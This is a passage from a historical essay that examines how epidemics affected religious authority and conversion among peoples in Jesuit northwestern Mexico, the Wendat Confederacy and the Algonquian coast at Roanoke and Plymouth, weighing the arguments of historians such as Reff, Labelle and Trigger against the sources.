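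This would help with a problem in Reff's argument. If healers lost their authority because their patients died, the Jesuits should have lost theirs too, since he estimates that most peoples lost another 90 percent of their population after the missions arrived. Reff answers that the priests usually escaped the disease, blamed it on idolatry and nursed the sick. The nursing may have mattered most, if it saved lives as it seems to have done among the Hopi in 1898–99.

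Requests from healthy people are better evidence than baptism totals. By 1623 the people of Ures, in Sonora, had prepared a house for a priest and a place for Mass, although no priest had visited them. When four Nebome men shot and wounded one of the Ures chiefs, his people sent word to a Jesuit in a neighbouring district instead of taking revenge. In 1620 an Opata chief whom the Jesuits called the Great Sisibotari travelled to San Felipe with other leaders to ask for baptism. A year later he returned with a group of children and left them there for instruction.

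Some missions may have supported an existing leader rather than replaced a lost one. Neighbouring chiefs travelled with the Great Sisibotari, who evidently thought a mission would be useful to him. The Jesuits in turn relied on Indigenous governors and church officers, and bought chocolate and rosary beads for their loyal followers.

Gifts and soldiers also make it harder to explain why people sought baptism. Ambrogio describes a dispute among the Mayo in 1614 that began when people from a mission accidentally damaged an unbaptised man's crop. The priest settled it by giving the man a piece of iron. The man then gathered sixteen relatives and asked for baptism, because he wanted to live under such a good law. Ambrogio concludes that the priest's ability to restore order impressed the man more than the gift did. That may be true, but iron was valuable, and the story comes from a missionary.

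In Sonora, the Spanish captain Diego Martínez de Hurdaide visited the Ayvino in 1623 and encouraged them to keep wanting priests. Few villagers would have told a commander that they no longer wanted priests.

Reff described Indigenous people's acceptance of the Jesuits as "an opportunistic endeavor". Ambrogio finds that description too simple for the missions as a whole, but agrees with Reff that people in northwestern Mexico valued priests chiefly as organisers.

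### The comparison with Rome

Reff later looked for the same process in western Europe, where no foreign army had brought Christianity. *Plagues, Priests and Demons* compares the region between about 150 and 800 with colonial Mexico. He points out that Christianity had only limited success in its first century, then spread quickly in the late second and third centuries as the Roman Empire began to break down.

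In *Disease and the Rise of Christianity in Europe, 150–800 C.E.*, Reff (2005) argues that epidemics played a large part in Christianity's rise. The Roman Empire had nearly 50 million people, and ships could cross the Mediterranean from end to end in three weeks, so infections could spread quickly between crowded cities. Reff argues that smallpox, measles, plague and malaria shattered many communities. Christian congregations, and later monasteries, made caring for orphans and the sick one of their main duties, and people whose families and towns had fallen apart could rebuild their lives around these institutions.

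The comparison is useful because Roman Christians, unlike immune foreigners, caught the same diseases as their neighbours. Nobody could easily conclude that God was sparing them, unless good nursing kept more of them alive. If epidemics did help Christianity spread in Rome, an organisation that fed and nursed people might have been enough, without the kind of selective mortality McNeill described.

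The Roman evidence for this is thin, however, because chroniclers often mention an epidemic in a single line. Jerome's entry for 332, for example, records that a "countless multitude" died of pestilence and famine in Syria and Cilicia. Reff tries to fill the gaps by reading some stories of miraculous cures as disguised references to epidemics. This is close to circular, because he also uses epidemics to explain why such stories became so popular.

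The two cases also differ greatly. Conversion took centuries in Europe, where the church had the support of the Roman state from the fourth century. In northwestern Mexico it took a few decades, with Spanish soldiers nearby from the start. Some of the resemblance exists because the Jesuits borrowed scenes from the same texts that Reff compares with theirs. Even a close parallel would show only that epidemics and conversion had happened together twice. Roads, trade and newcomers could have spread both disease and religion in each case.

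### The revolts in the Sierra Madre

In the mountains, people who had lived through the same epidemics tried to drive out the priests. The Acaxee revolted in 1601, only a few years after the Jesuits began working among them. Their leader, Perico, called himself a bishop and performed his own masses, baptisms and marriages. The Xixime revolted in 1610, three years after the Jesuits reached them. In 1616 the Tepehuan began what Reff considers probably the most serious Indigenous uprising of the colonial period in northern New Spain. They killed eight Jesuits, as well as settlers and their servants. Their prophet, Quautlatas, had promised that anyone who died fighting the Spaniards would come back to life.

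According to the Jesuits, the leaders of these revolts blamed baptism for the deaths and promised that people would be healthy again without the priests. The Jesuits had a motive for emphasising religion, since it made martyrs of their dead colleagues and drew attention away from harsh treatment in the missions and mines. Perico's masses also fitted their belief that the Devil liked to imitate the church. But their reports that people blamed baptism are credible, because missionaries recorded the same accusation in peaceful villages, where it only made their own work look less successful.

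The historian Susan Deeds calls these uprisings first-generation rebellions because they broke out while many people still remembered life before the missions. She links them to epidemics, forced resettlement and the demand for labour in the Spanish mines. Their leaders wanted to restore the old order but borrowed titles and rites from the new one. The rebellions fit Wallace's definition of a revitalization movement about as well as Taki Onqoy does.

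The revolts are difficult for Reff's thesis because they show that some religious leaders kept or gained enough authority to start a war after years of epidemics. He suggests that if the Jesuits had arrived later, native priests would probably have found a new explanation for disease and built a religion around it. His example is Dahomey in West Africa, where before 1850 smallpox cults taught that a god was punishing people for sorcery and other offences. People in the Sierra Madre and the Tehueco on the coastal plain seem to have done something similar when the Jesuits were already there. At the time of the first missions, the Tehueco were making offerings to a god associated with lightning to keep disease away from their lands.

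### Who stayed and who rose

If the number of deaths determined which peoples rebelled, the worst-hit peoples should have rebelled and the others should have stayed in the missions. Reff's estimates allow only a rough comparison:

| People | Jesuits begin work | Population near that date | Population about 1625 | General revolt before 1625 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mayo | 1614 | 30,000 | 15,900 | None |
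| Yaqui | 1617 | 35,000 | 20,450 | None |
| Acaxee | 1590s | 12,000–16,000 | 1,065 | 1601 |
| Northern Tepehuan | 1590s | 12,000–16,000 | 1,412 | 1616 |
| Xixime | 1607 | 20,000 (in 1597) | 5,380 | 1610 |

The mountain peoples appear to have lost far more, but their later population figures date from after the revolts and leave out anyone who had fled. The Jesuit historian Pérez de Ribas put Indigenous deaths in the Tepehuan revolt at 1,000. Reff argues that even three times that number would be small beside the deaths from disease. That is probably true, but it doesn't establish how many people had left. The estimates for the Acaxee are also uncertain, since one of Reff's own tables gives 20,000 for the 1590s. Heavy mortality alone doesn't explain the revolts, because the Mayo and Yaqui lost more than two-fifths of their people within a decade of the first missions and did not revolt.

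The mines are a more promising explanation. Reff (2006), in *Indian mortality in northwestern New Spain, 1500-1678*, notes that most communities in the region largely escaped exploitation by miners and encomenderos, and that the Jesuits had almost sole control over the people of northern Sinaloa and Sonora. In the mountains, missions and mining camps were close together. By 1678 many Acaxee and Xixime spoke more Nahuatl than their own languages, having learned it from mineworkers from the south. Tepehuan families were more likely than Yaqui families to see the priest as one of the Spanish settlers rather than as an alternative to them. But the mines also brought infection, so they could have increased both deaths and resentment, and the two effects are hard to separate.

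The peoples also entered the missions on different terms. The Yaqui had soundly beaten Hurdaide's forces before they unexpectedly asked for peace in 1609. The following year 150 of them came to San Felipe to confirm it, and priests did not begin work in their towns until 1617. If the epidemic of 1606–07 reached the Yaqui, it may have persuaded them to negotiate, but they were still strong enough to bargain. The Xixime, by contrast, accepted baptism in large numbers only after the Spaniards had put down their revolt. Reff's account of conversion with little force fits the Yaqui much better than the Xixime.

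Some people on the Pacific side resisted the missions. In 1594, a year after the first great epidemic there, a group led by Nacabeba killed Gonzalo de Tapia, one of the two founders of the San Felipe mission. A group of Ocoroni adults later rebelled and left sixteen of their children behind in the Jesuit school. In 1626, some Nebome destroyed several churches and wounded a priest.

In the late sixteenth and early seventeenth centuries, many Tarahumara left their lowland villages for the canyons of southwestern Chihuahua, where they had less contact with Spaniards and with infected neighbours. Disease still reached them, and Reff estimates that only about 13,000 were left in 1678. But their numbers recovered, and about 44,000 lived in the region in 1944. Moving away may have protected them better than baptism or revolt would have.

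People who had rebelled could also return to Christian rites when disease struck again. During the epidemic of 1607, six years after the Acaxee revolt began, as many as a thousand Acaxee at a time walked in processions and whipped themselves to atone for their sins. They had lost a war, so it is hard to know how willingly they took part. At Zape, the Tepehuan burned a painting of the Virgin during their revolt. Pérez de Ribas reported that the Jesuits gathered the ashes, mixed them with holy water and gave the mixture to the sick, and that many recovered.

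## The Wendat Confederacy, 1634–1650: leaders lost and rival policies abandoned

Unlike the Jesuits in northwestern Mexico, the French Jesuits who began a mission among the Wendat in 1634 had no Spanish soldiers nearby. The Wendat, whom the French called Hurons, farmed the land between Georgian Bay and Lake Simcoe, in what is now southern Ontario. They were allies and trading partners of the French, who had no power to govern them. Even in the late 1640s the mission had only forty-two Frenchmen, eighteen of them Jesuits, according to the *Preface to Vol. XXXIII* of the Jesuits' collected reports. European conquest therefore did not cause what happened to Wendat leaders in the 1630s. Terrollion (2019) argues in *Façonner le Sauvage* that since the missionaries could not force anyone to convert, the Wendat must have been partly responsible for their own conversion.

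Most of the evidence comes from the Relations, annual reports that the Jesuits published partly to raise money from French readers, as Frank (1992) explains in *Rivals of the Word*. François-Joseph Le Mercier's account of the 1637 crisis, translated in Thwaites's *The Jesuit Relations and Allied Documents*, is the fullest. He and his colleagues expected and to some extent welcomed martyrdom, so they had little reason to play down the threats against them.

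### Government by persuasion

The confederacy consisted of four nations, the Bear, Rock, Cord and Deer, and perhaps a fifth, the Marsh. *They Only Spoke in Sighs* (Labelle 2009) describes its two kinds of leader. Civil headmen handled foreign relations, feasts and councils of peace. War chiefs, who won their position through bravery, trained the warriors and planned campaigns. They normally stayed out of civil business and could not reward or punish anyone, even their own men.

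Women largely decided who became a headman. The senior woman of a clan consulted other women and nominated a man from the clan, and the existing headmen accepted or rejected him. The women had another chance to stop him at the feast for the new headman. The Jesuits reported that if two women did not lead the song for his dead predecessor, people expected only violence under the new headman.

A village often had several civil headmen of equal rank. Samuel de Champlain, the founder of Quebec, observed that the older men settled village affairs in council by "a plurality of voices" and that no chief had absolute command. A headman therefore had to keep persuading people to support his policy, and if he died, nobody was obliged to continue it.

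### Four epidemics in six years

Migliore's *Viral Infections among the Huron* follows the anthropologist Bruce Trigger in listing four epidemics: influenza or measles in 1634–35, influenza in 1636–37, an unidentified disease in 1637 and smallpox in 1639–40. Three began just after Wendat traders returned from the French posts on the St Lawrence. The disease of 1637, which some scholars think was scarlet fever, spread north from the Susquehannock.

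Trigger estimated that the population fell by half, from about 18,000 to 9,000. Labelle gives a figure of up to 60 percent, while Jesuits of Canada, the order's present-day organisation there, says almost a third. The loss could have been greater than any of these. Champlain and other writers of the period put the original population at 30,000 to 40,000, and an archaeologist whom Migliore cites thinks they were right. If so, and if 9,000 survived, at least 70 percent died.

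The smallpox epidemic at the end probably caused most of these deaths. Fifty people died in the village of Ossossané in 1636, from which Trigger estimated that the 1636 epidemic killed about 500 people across the confederacy, less than 3 percent of his population estimate of 18,000. The Wendat therefore probably still had most of their people when the political crisis of 1637 came.

Leaders may have run a higher risk of infection than others. Village councils met every day, and headmen organised feasts for guests from other villages, where hosts smoked a pipe and passed it on. A man could infect others before he felt ill. Migliore thinks such gatherings helped spread disease, though he does not estimate how many headmen died.

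In *The Children of Aataentsic* (1976), Trigger suggested that the Wendat lost many experienced headmen, some of them before they could teach their heirs. Labelle found the idea plausible but hypothetical, and searched the Jesuit reports for specific headmen.

### Taretande and Aenon

Taretande was a civil headman of the Bear nation from Ihonatiria, where the Jesuits had settled. They gave tobacco to anyone who attended their religious classes. Taretande came, joked about the teaching, took the tobacco and said he had come only for that. He became more hostile as more people died. At a council in 1636 he threw burning coals at the priests. At another, on 4 January 1637, he blamed them for the disease and said that if anyone in his family died, he would split the head of the first Frenchman he saw.

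At least six other Bear headmen supported Taretande. That evening he and his brother went to the Jesuits' cabin and pressed them to confess to sorcery, for which the penalty could be death. He admitted that the council would not agree unanimously to kill them, but said several headmen had resolved to send them back to Quebec in the spring. Within days his household fell ill. His relatives died one after another, and he died on 12 January. None of them accepted baptism during the illness. His mother, whom the Jesuits had baptised in 1635, told them before she died that she regretted it.

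The Jesuits did not leave that spring, and Labelle concludes that Taretande's policy ended with his death. Losing him must have weakened the policy, since he had brought its supporters together, but the epidemic was also easing. In another volume of *The Jesuit Relations and Allied Documents*, the head of the mission, Jean de Brébeuf, reported in May 1637 that the missionaries had regained their influence as the disease abated and had baptised more than two hundred people. Headmen who had wanted the Jesuits gone in January may have had less reason to want it in May. Others proposed expelling the Jesuits again when deaths increased.

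Aenon, a headman of the northern Bear villages, wanted a closer alliance with the French. The Iroquois, the Wendat's main enemies, were raiding from what is now New York State. Aenon proposed that five villages combine into one large fortified town, where the French would join them. The French would supply guns and the Wendat fighting men. He lobbied for the plan for six months. In the spring of 1636 he sent for Brébeuf to get a final answer in private, because the Jesuits' cabin was always full of visitors and the villages that wanted to keep the priests might grow suspicious. Brébeuf thought Aenon would win if persistence decided the matter.

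Aenon also protected the Jesuits. On 4 January he told Taretande that threats against them would ruin the country, and said they would be welcome in his own village. At another council, Aenon spoke last, after the headmen had agreed to kill the priests. He shamed or frightened the headmen so much that they begged the priests not to tell their superiors about the plan, for fear that the French would treat the Wendat badly at the trading posts.

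In early August 1637 Aenon travelled to Trois-Rivières, on the St Lawrence, to discuss the alliance with the French governor, and fell ill on arrival. He gave the governor a present, urged the Wendat with him not to harm the French in their country, and said that since he had to die, it was good to die near the French. The French buried him in their own cemetery. That autumn one of his relatives nearly killed a Jesuit who had made the voyage in his canoe, so Aenon's policy towards the French evidently had little influence even on his own family.

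Nobody built the fortified town. Labelle suggests that the town and French guns might have saved the Wendat from defeat in 1649. This is possible, but by her dates the plan was already struggling before Aenon died. He had asked for a final answer in the spring of 1636 and still had no town when he died more than a year later. By then the Jesuits were building a second house at Ossossané. Taretande and Aenon were the most persistent advocates of their policies, and their deaths made those policies harder to carry out, but neither man had won general agreement.

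### Why people suspected the Jesuits

According to Migliore, Wendat healers recognised three causes of illness. They treated natural ailments with herbs and sweat baths. They traced other illnesses to an unsatisfied desire of the patient's soul, which neighbours tried to satisfy with gifts, dances or feasts. If these methods failed, they suspected that a witch had put a foreign object into the patient's body, and a shaman had to remove it. People in the neighbouring Tobacco Nation were therefore making an ordinary diagnosis when they heard that a sick man had vomited blood with a lead pellet in it and concluded that a Frenchman had bewitched him.

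The first two kinds of treatment did not stop the new diseases. A shaman named Tonneraouanont prescribed a game of lacrosse to cure the whole country. Headmen had it announced in every village and the young men played hard, but people went on falling ill. That made witchcraft seem a more likely cause, and the Jesuits were obvious suspects.

The Wendat found many of the Jesuits' possessions and habits strange. Le Mercier wrote that people took the mission's clock for the demon of death and its life-size paintings of Christ and the Virgin for the source of the sickness. People also wondered what the priests did behind a closed door in the morning and why they sang in the evening. One headman worried about a weather vane until the Jesuits explained it. According to another rumour, the priests had brought a corpse from France and kept something deadly in the tabernacle, the box for consecrated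 bread. Le Mercier suspected that a convert had talked too freely about what the tabernacle held. One village decided to stop using French kettles.

The priests also sought out the sick, whom Wendat usually visited only if they were close relatives. "You care for only the sick and the dead," people told them. Like their colleagues in Mexico, the priests often baptised the dying, so people noticed that death followed baptism. *Le Jeune's Relation, 1637* describes a man named Sononresk, who thought that baptism had cured him because the water had entered his head and run down to his sore throat, but he died the next day.

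Many Wendat saw the Jesuits' recovery from disease as further evidence of their guilt. Francesco Bressani, another missionary, recalled that almost all the Jesuits fell ill at once during the smallpox epidemic and recovered in a few days without a doctor or medicine, while the people around them took every remedy they had and nearly all died. McNeill would have expected this contrast to win converts. It did not necessarily discredit Wendat healers, either. During the influenza epidemic, the Jesuits had accepted remedies from Tonneraouanont and recovered in three days, as he had predicted. Jesuits of Canada notes that they never credited him.

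In 1640 Marie de l'Incarnation, an Ursuline nun in Quebec, reported a speech by an elderly and respected Wendat woman. Her letter appears in Macmillan's *A French Nun Reports a Huron Woman's Views of the Jesuits, 1640*. The woman promised to prove that the Jesuits were killing people with spells. When they settled in a village where everyone was well, she said, all but three or four people soon died, and the same thing happened when they moved to another. In villages they only visited, only the cabins they had not entered escaped. She concluded that the spells came out of their mouths when they prayed or read their books, and that their guns sent the magic everywhere. She warned that nobody would be left, young or old, unless the Wendat killed the Jesuits promptly, and everyone who heard her agreed.

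The speech had been relayed by at least one other person and translated into French before Marie wrote it down, so the wording is probably not the speaker's. But the speaker reasoned carefully, comparing villages before and after the Jesuits arrived, and cabins they had entered with cabins they had not. The weakness in her reasoning is that the priests looked for the sick, so they were more likely to enter a cabin where someone was already infected. They may also have carried the disease from one cabin to the next. Migliore thinks their visits probably helped it spread. If so, the speaker was partly right to blame the priests, although spells were not the cause.

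The missionaries accepted much of her evidence. Marie explained that God let death accompany the priests to purify the converts' faith. Jérôme Lalemant admitted that the most people died where the Jesuits baptised the most. He added in the *Relation of 1640* that in cabins that had shut the priests out, even the gravely ill often recovered within days. He found it harder to forgive the story that the Jesuits kept the disease in a gun barrel. A similar idea appears in a Wendat oral tradition retold by the ethnologist Marius Barbeau, in which a white man gives someone a bottle with smallpox in it and the disease spreads until a skunk fights it off.

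### The council of August 1637

The most dangerous meeting for the Jesuits was a general council that opened on 4 August 1637. Le Mercier's report, finished on 9 June 1638, places the council in the previous summer, although Labelle dates it to 1638. The council met to consider a war, and the delegates spent most of the first night discussing peace with their allies. At a separate evening session, leaders of three nations discussed the priests.

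Ontitarac, an old blind man who presided, told the delegates that their survival was at stake and that they had to find out who was causing the disease. They sighed and listed the dead and sick in their families. Then they pressed Brébeuf to produce a piece of bewitched cloth, promising to spare his life if he admitted having it. He told them to search the mission and throw all its cloth into the lake. Ontitarac replied that sorcerers talked just like that. When Brébeuf began to preach about God's rewards and punishments, Ontitarac interrupted to ask about the cloth again. Some delegates fell asleep and others went home. As he left, one old man told Brébeuf that if anyone split his head, they would not say a word. After midnight, the remaining delegates put off the decision until the traders returned from Quebec.

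The Wendat allowed people to kill suspected sorcerers without penalty, so the council could have treated killing the Jesuits as lawful. No one at the session openly defended them, but the council reached no decision because it needed broad agreement. The same requirement had stopped Taretande in January.

Trade probably mattered too. Many Wendat men were at the French posts that August, where the French could have taken revenge on them. Le Mercier does not say that the delegates were thinking of this, but it would explain why they waited, and Aenon's opponents had worried about it before. The traders came home in October delighted with their reception. The French at Trois-Rivières had explained the sickness in the same terms as the missionaries and had openly honoured an image of Christ, which made it seem less likely that such pictures were used for secret magic.

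The threats soon began again. Late in October friends warned the Jesuits that a council had decided to kill them. Brébeuf and four others signed a farewell letter, and Brébeuf invited the village to an *atsataion*, the feast that a Wendat gave when he was near death. By 6 November the threats had stopped. Le Mercier credited Saint Joseph, but he also recorded that the priests had stayed calm when they first answered the accusation, and that Wendat later told them their case would have been settled on the spot if they had changed colour or hesitated.

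The smallpox epidemic of 1639–40 put the Jesuits in danger again. The first Wendat to bring the disease home landed below the Jesuits' new house, and the nearest villages suffered first. According to Lalemant, most speakers in the general councils now wanted to kill the priests, and only a few elders preferred banishment. Again, nobody killed them. Frank points out that the Wendat killed no Jesuits before the Iroquois attacks of the 1640s. The Cayuse of Oregon, by contrast, killed the missionaries Marcus and Narcissa Whitman during an epidemic in 1847.

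The Wendat government worked by persuasion, so it would often have failed to act when its members disagreed, even in years without epidemics. These failed councils are therefore weak evidence that authority had collapsed.

### War chiefs in civil councils

Labelle's most original argument is that war chiefs took over the work of dead civil headmen. She quotes one of Brébeuf's two fiercest accusers, a war chief who told a council in August 1637 that he hardly ever spoke except on war, but had to now because "all the other Captains are dead." He was exaggerating, since leaders of three nations were present, including the chief of council for the whole country. He probably meant the leaders of his own village or family, which he said the disease had reduced to two people. Even so, his speech is good evidence of a war chief doing a civil leader's job because others had died.

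Her other main example is weaker. In July 1637 a leading war chief named Ondesson asked the Jesuits to explain themselves to a council at Angoutenc, a village that had suffered badly. They did, and the council invited them to visit. Labelle calls this a diplomatic success. But in Le Mercier's account another notable came with Ondesson, and the village still had several captains for different kinds of business. Brébeuf wrote that after a feast interrupted the council, the members met again and resolved to kill some Frenchman.

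The clearest claim that the old leaders had lost legitimacy came from an uncle of Louis de Sainte-Foy. He told the Jesuits that autumn that the old men no longer had any influence and that the young men managed everything. As proof he mentioned two sorcerers whom the young men had recently killed. The Jesuits took this as a threat, and it probably was one. He had come on behalf of several captains who had spoken against the priests in August, had then fallen sick, and now wanted to know what they should do to recover. These captains evidently still had enough standing to send an envoy, and they thought the priests might be able to cure them as well as kill them.

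Labelle connects the change of leaders to a change of policy. In 1634 the Wendat made peace with the Seneca, the closest and most dangerous of the five Iroquois nations, but in 1638 they broke the treaty. She argues that war chiefs turned to fighting because they knew it better than making peace. She thinks it unlikely that the Wendat broke the treaty to take captives they could adopt in place of their dead, because they had just taken in six or seven hundred Wenroronon refugees from what is now upstate New York. But they may still have wanted captives, because refugees who arrived as a group may not have replaced particular sons and brothers.

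Labelle's explanation is reasonable, but she names no war chief who argued for breaking the peace. The Wendat also still knew how to negotiate. Le Mercier was impressed by the prudence of the all-night discussion in August 1637, and in the late 1640s the Wendat were discussing peace with one of the Iroquois nations.

She also believes that women lost political power, because so many men had died that clan mothers had to accept whoever was left as headmen. This could well have happened, but her examples are of women deciding about baptism, not choosing headmen. The mother of a sick boy named Arahkie threatened the priests with a burning brand when they kept trying to baptise him. The woman whose speech Marie reported could still win over a whole gathering in 1640.

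### What converts hoped to gain

The number of baptisms in the 1630s is a poor measure of belief. Le Mercier counted more than a hundred at Ossossané in about a year, and forty-four of those baptised were dead by the time he wrote. Survivors drew different lessons from what happened to their own families. The first Christian there, a man baptised as Pierre, had a family that came through the winter comfortably, but after his public baptism he lost his niece, his wife, a daughter and his brother-in-law, and neighbours blamed the ceremony. Joseph Chiwatenhwa, a headman's nephew, accepted baptism in August 1637 when he seemed to be dying. He recovered, gave a feast to celebrate and became the Jesuits' most valuable helper.

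Wendat could want baptism without losing faith in their own rites. Many thought of it as a healing ceremony, which annoyed the missionaries, according to Jesuits of Canada. Others refused baptism because they wanted to join their dead relatives, who the priests said were in hell. One sick woman gave this reason in 1637, and gave in only when a priest told her that the damned could not comfort one another. As more families had relatives who had died baptised, the same wish may have begun to draw people to baptism.

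Historians have often linked the conversions to the deaths of ritual specialists. The Wendat certainly lost some, and others failed in public, but the *Relation of 1640* also shows people competing for the role. One man announced that villages would catch plenty of fish if they sent him presents and burned tobacco in his honour, and several villages accepted. When two headmen from a village that had refused drowned in a storm, the Jesuits themselves thought that the devil must be helping him. Another diviner lost credit after he said he saw enemies coming, but none arrived. He murdered his wife to fake an attack, and a man later killed him as a sorcerer. These stories concern fishing and war rather than disease, but they suggest that individual diviners could fail without discrediting divination.

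Guns gave war leaders a more immediate motive to convert. The Iroquois already had guns from the Dutch and English, and the French governor let only Christian converts have arquebuses, an early kind of gun. Paul Le Jeune, the Jesuit superior at Quebec, openly called this "a powerful attraction to win them." In the 1630s the Jesuits could find barely two or three warriors among their converts, but by 1642 they counted twenty-two in a single war band, most of them captains or other important men.

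One convert, the war chief Martin Tehoachiakwan, told his people that the enemy was at the door and their affairs were desperate. He said he feared only the devils in hell, not the Iroquois, and would become a Christian the next day. He may have meant it, although the words come from a Jesuit report. Still, conversions among warriors rose after the great epidemics, during a war in which baptism gave a man access to better weapons. That timing fits the need for guns better than despair over smallpox. Labelle thinks disease contributed indirectly by bringing war chiefs into diplomacy with the French, after which the chiefs persuaded others to convert.

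### Christians and traditionalists

Conversion could cut a family off from its neighbours. Anne, a woman of high rank, was seventy when she was baptised in 1640, after or along with her two daughters and her niece. The younger women all died of disease, leaving her to care for three small grandchildren. She was sick and nearly blind, and could not gather firewood or feed the babies. Other women would normally have helped, but none did, because the family had become Christian. At least two of the children died. The Jesuits had an obvious use for a story about a suffering convert, but it also helps explain why many women refused baptism.

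Historians disagree about how much this religious division contributed to the Iroquois victory of 1649. Labelle quotes Ian Steele's view that the Wendat could not resist because their population had fallen, and adds that they had also lost leaders such as Taretande and Aenon. Frank gives the religious quarrel more weight, arguing that it split a formerly united society and, along with other changes the Jesuits had brought, weakened the Wendat just as Iroquois attacks increased. Terrollion also describes the Iroquois raids as putting pressure on a divided country, and discusses traditionalists' attempts to bring converts back into the community.

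Frank is probably right that the quarrel made defence harder, but "formerly unified" is an overstatement, because Taretande and Aenon were already fighting over the Jesuits in 1637, when very few healthy people had converted. Population loss, access to guns and the quarrel also affected one another. With half their people gone, the Wendat needed French weapons more, and the rule about who could have them gave some leaders a reason to break with their neighbours' religion.

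Wendat resistance also outlasted the epidemics. The confederacy fought the Iroquois for about ten years after it broke its peace with the Seneca, and most of those years came after the smallpox had passed. When the Iroquois drove the Wendat from their country, many Christian Wendat followed the missionaries towards Quebec and placed themselves under the missionaries' authority.

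## The Algonquian coast, 1585–1650s: Roanoke, Plymouth and Martha's Vineyard

Fifty years before the Wendat accused French priests of killing them with spells, Algonquian-speaking people on the coast of what is now North Carolina similarly concluded that a party of English colonists was killing them with disease. Wingina, the Algonquian leader, prayed with the colonists, and his people asked the English to turn the disease on their enemies. Within a year, Wingina wanted nothing more to do with the colonists.

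### Invisible bullets at Roanoke

The colonists, 108 men led by the soldier Ralph Lane, settled on Roanoke Island in July 1585. Their flagship had run aground on the way in, and seawater had spoiled most of their food. They had arrived too late to plant, so they depended on corn from Wingina's people, the Roanoke.

Thomas Hariot, the expedition's scientist, wrote in *A Briefe and True Report of the New Found Land of Virginia* that people in some towns began to die within days of an English visit. About twenty died in some towns, forty or sixty in others, and 120 in one. The greatest chief he knew of ruled eighteen towns and could raise seven or eight hundred fighting men, or about forty per town. In a town of that size, 120 deaths could have been most of the population. The oldest men remembered nothing like the disease, and none of the English died or fell seriously ill while it lasted.

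People explained this in several ways. Because the English had no women with them and showed no interest in local ones, some thought they were men of an earlier generation who had come back to life. Others thought that more of the English were waiting in the air, invisible and without bodies, and were shooting invisible bullets into people. Still others thought the colonists fired the bullets from their own guns at any town that had offended them, however far away. Wingina and other friends of the English believed that the Christian God killed people at the colonists' request.

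Hariot accused the local healers of encouraging the story about bullets to excuse their ignorance. They sucked strings of blood out of their patients and said that the strings had been tied to the bullets. But the story also gave them a diagnosis and something to remove, much as witchcraft did for Wendat shamans. Hariot mentions nobody who turned on the healers for failing to cure the sick.

Wingina himself is one of the clearest reported cases, from any of these epidemics, of a ruler losing confidence in his own priests because of sickness. He often joined the English at prayer and sang psalms with them. Twice he fell so ill that he expected to die. Doubting that his priests could help, and fearing that he had offended the English and therefore their God, he sent for colonists to pray that he might live or else go to heaven. Many of his people did the same.

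Hariot had an interest in promoting colonization, however. He wrote that he had recorded these opinions to show that the people could be brought to "honour, obey, feare and loue vs". Encyclopedia Virginia, which reprints the passage as Hariot's *Diseases that Ravaged Indian Towns*, describes the 1588 edition as propaganda for a later colony. Hariot also claimed that the disease struck only towns that had plotted against the English, and that the English had left those towns unpunished out of gentleness. Yet in their first month the colonists had burned a village, Aquascogoc, over a missing silver cup. Hariot may also have missed outbreaks elsewhere, since the colonists were less likely to hear about deaths in places they had never visited.

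Still, Hariot had no obvious reason to invent one awkward exchange he reported. When other towns mistreated the English, Wingina's people begged the colonists to have their God kill the offenders. Hariot told them that such a prayer would be ungodly. People in those towns soon died anyway, and the Roanoke came to thank the English for doing in secret what they had refused to promise. They saw the English as useful allies who could kill with disease.

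### How the awe wore off

In the spring of 1586 Lane left the island to look for a mine on the mainland. While he was away, a rumour spread that peoples there had killed some of his men and starved the rest. According to Lane's own report, reproduced by Documenting the American South, the Roanoke had until then acknowledged the Christian God as the only one, but they now began to say that he "was not God", because he had let the English go hungry and be killed. They were judging him by whether he could protect the people who relied on him, as Wingina had judged his own priests.

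Lane then returned alive, with a powerful mainland chief's son as his hostage. This restored the credibility of Ensenore, Wingina's father, who had always said that the English served God and would do more harm dead than alive. Wingina, who had changed his name to Pemisapan that winter, had fish traps built for the colonists and sowed enough land to feed them for a year.

Ensenore died on 20 April. Pemisapan's brother Granganimeo, who had also spoken up for the English, had died a few months earlier. Lane gives no cause for either death. If disease killed them, it removed the colonists' supporters from the council, as it would later remove Aenon among the Wendat. Pemisapan moved to the mainland and stopped selling the colonists food. Lane became convinced that some 1,500 warriors were about to attack him. On 1 June he visited Pemisapan on a pretext and gave the watchword "Christ our victory",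 and his men opened fire. One of them cut off Pemisapan's head. The colonists sailed for England less than three weeks later.

Oberg (1994), in *Indians and Englishmen at the First Roanoke Colony*, doubts there was a conspiracy. Lane's main informant was the hostage, whose people had their own reasons to discredit Pemisapan, and the army never appeared. Pemisapan's people could have starved the colonists without fighting, simply by leaving the island. Oberg thinks Pemisapan wanted to get away from violent guests who ate his people's corn and made them ill. This is persuasive, and it means the same disease could have drawn him to English prayers in one season and driven him away in the next. He does not appear to have lost his own position because of the disease, since seven or eight of his chief men were with him when Lane's men fired.

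### The Wampanoag and the Narragansett

An epidemic changed the balance of power in southern New England before any English family had settled there. It began in 1616 or 1617 and lasted until at least 1619. American Heritage's *God…would Destroy Them, And Give Their Country To Another People…* traces it along the coast from Narragansett Bay to the Kennebec River in Maine, and no more than twenty or thirty miles inland. An English captain who saw survivors in 1619 called it the plague. The spots on their skin fit typhus better, according to the essay, while a master's thesis, *Saints, “Savages,” and Smallpox* (2012), argues for smallpox. Writers of the period claimed that nine in ten people died. Some villagers fled, though, so a village could have lost nine-tenths of its people with fewer than that dying.

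The Wampanoag, who lived around Cape Cod and to its west, were in the middle of this area. Their enemies the Narragansett, on the far side of the bay, largely escaped the epidemic. Massasoit, the leading Wampanoag sachem (a hereditary chief), therefore had far fewer men than before, while his most dangerous neighbours had about as many as ever.

In December 1620 the *Mayflower* colonists occupied one of the empty Wampanoag villages and called it Plymouth. Half of them died that winter, and at the worst point only six or seven were fit enough to nurse the others. The powwows, New England's Native ritual specialists, met in a swamp for three days to curse the newcomers. But in March 1621 Massasoit walked into Plymouth with sixty men, enough to destroy it, and agreed to a pact of mutual defence. The likely reason, recorded by the colonist Edward Winslow, was that Massasoit was at war with the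 Narragansett and thought English guns would help him.

American Heritage emphasises fear instead. Massasoit trembled as he sat beside the governor, and a visitor that year thought the plague had broken the Wampanoags' courage. Massasoit may well have been afraid, but he could have had reasons other than believing that God favoured the English. Europeans had recently lured some Wampanoags onto a ship and killed them with its cannon. Even if he was frightened, he could still have made a sensible choice, because his people had suffered heavy direct losses and needed an ally, and he still had enough authority to commit them to one.

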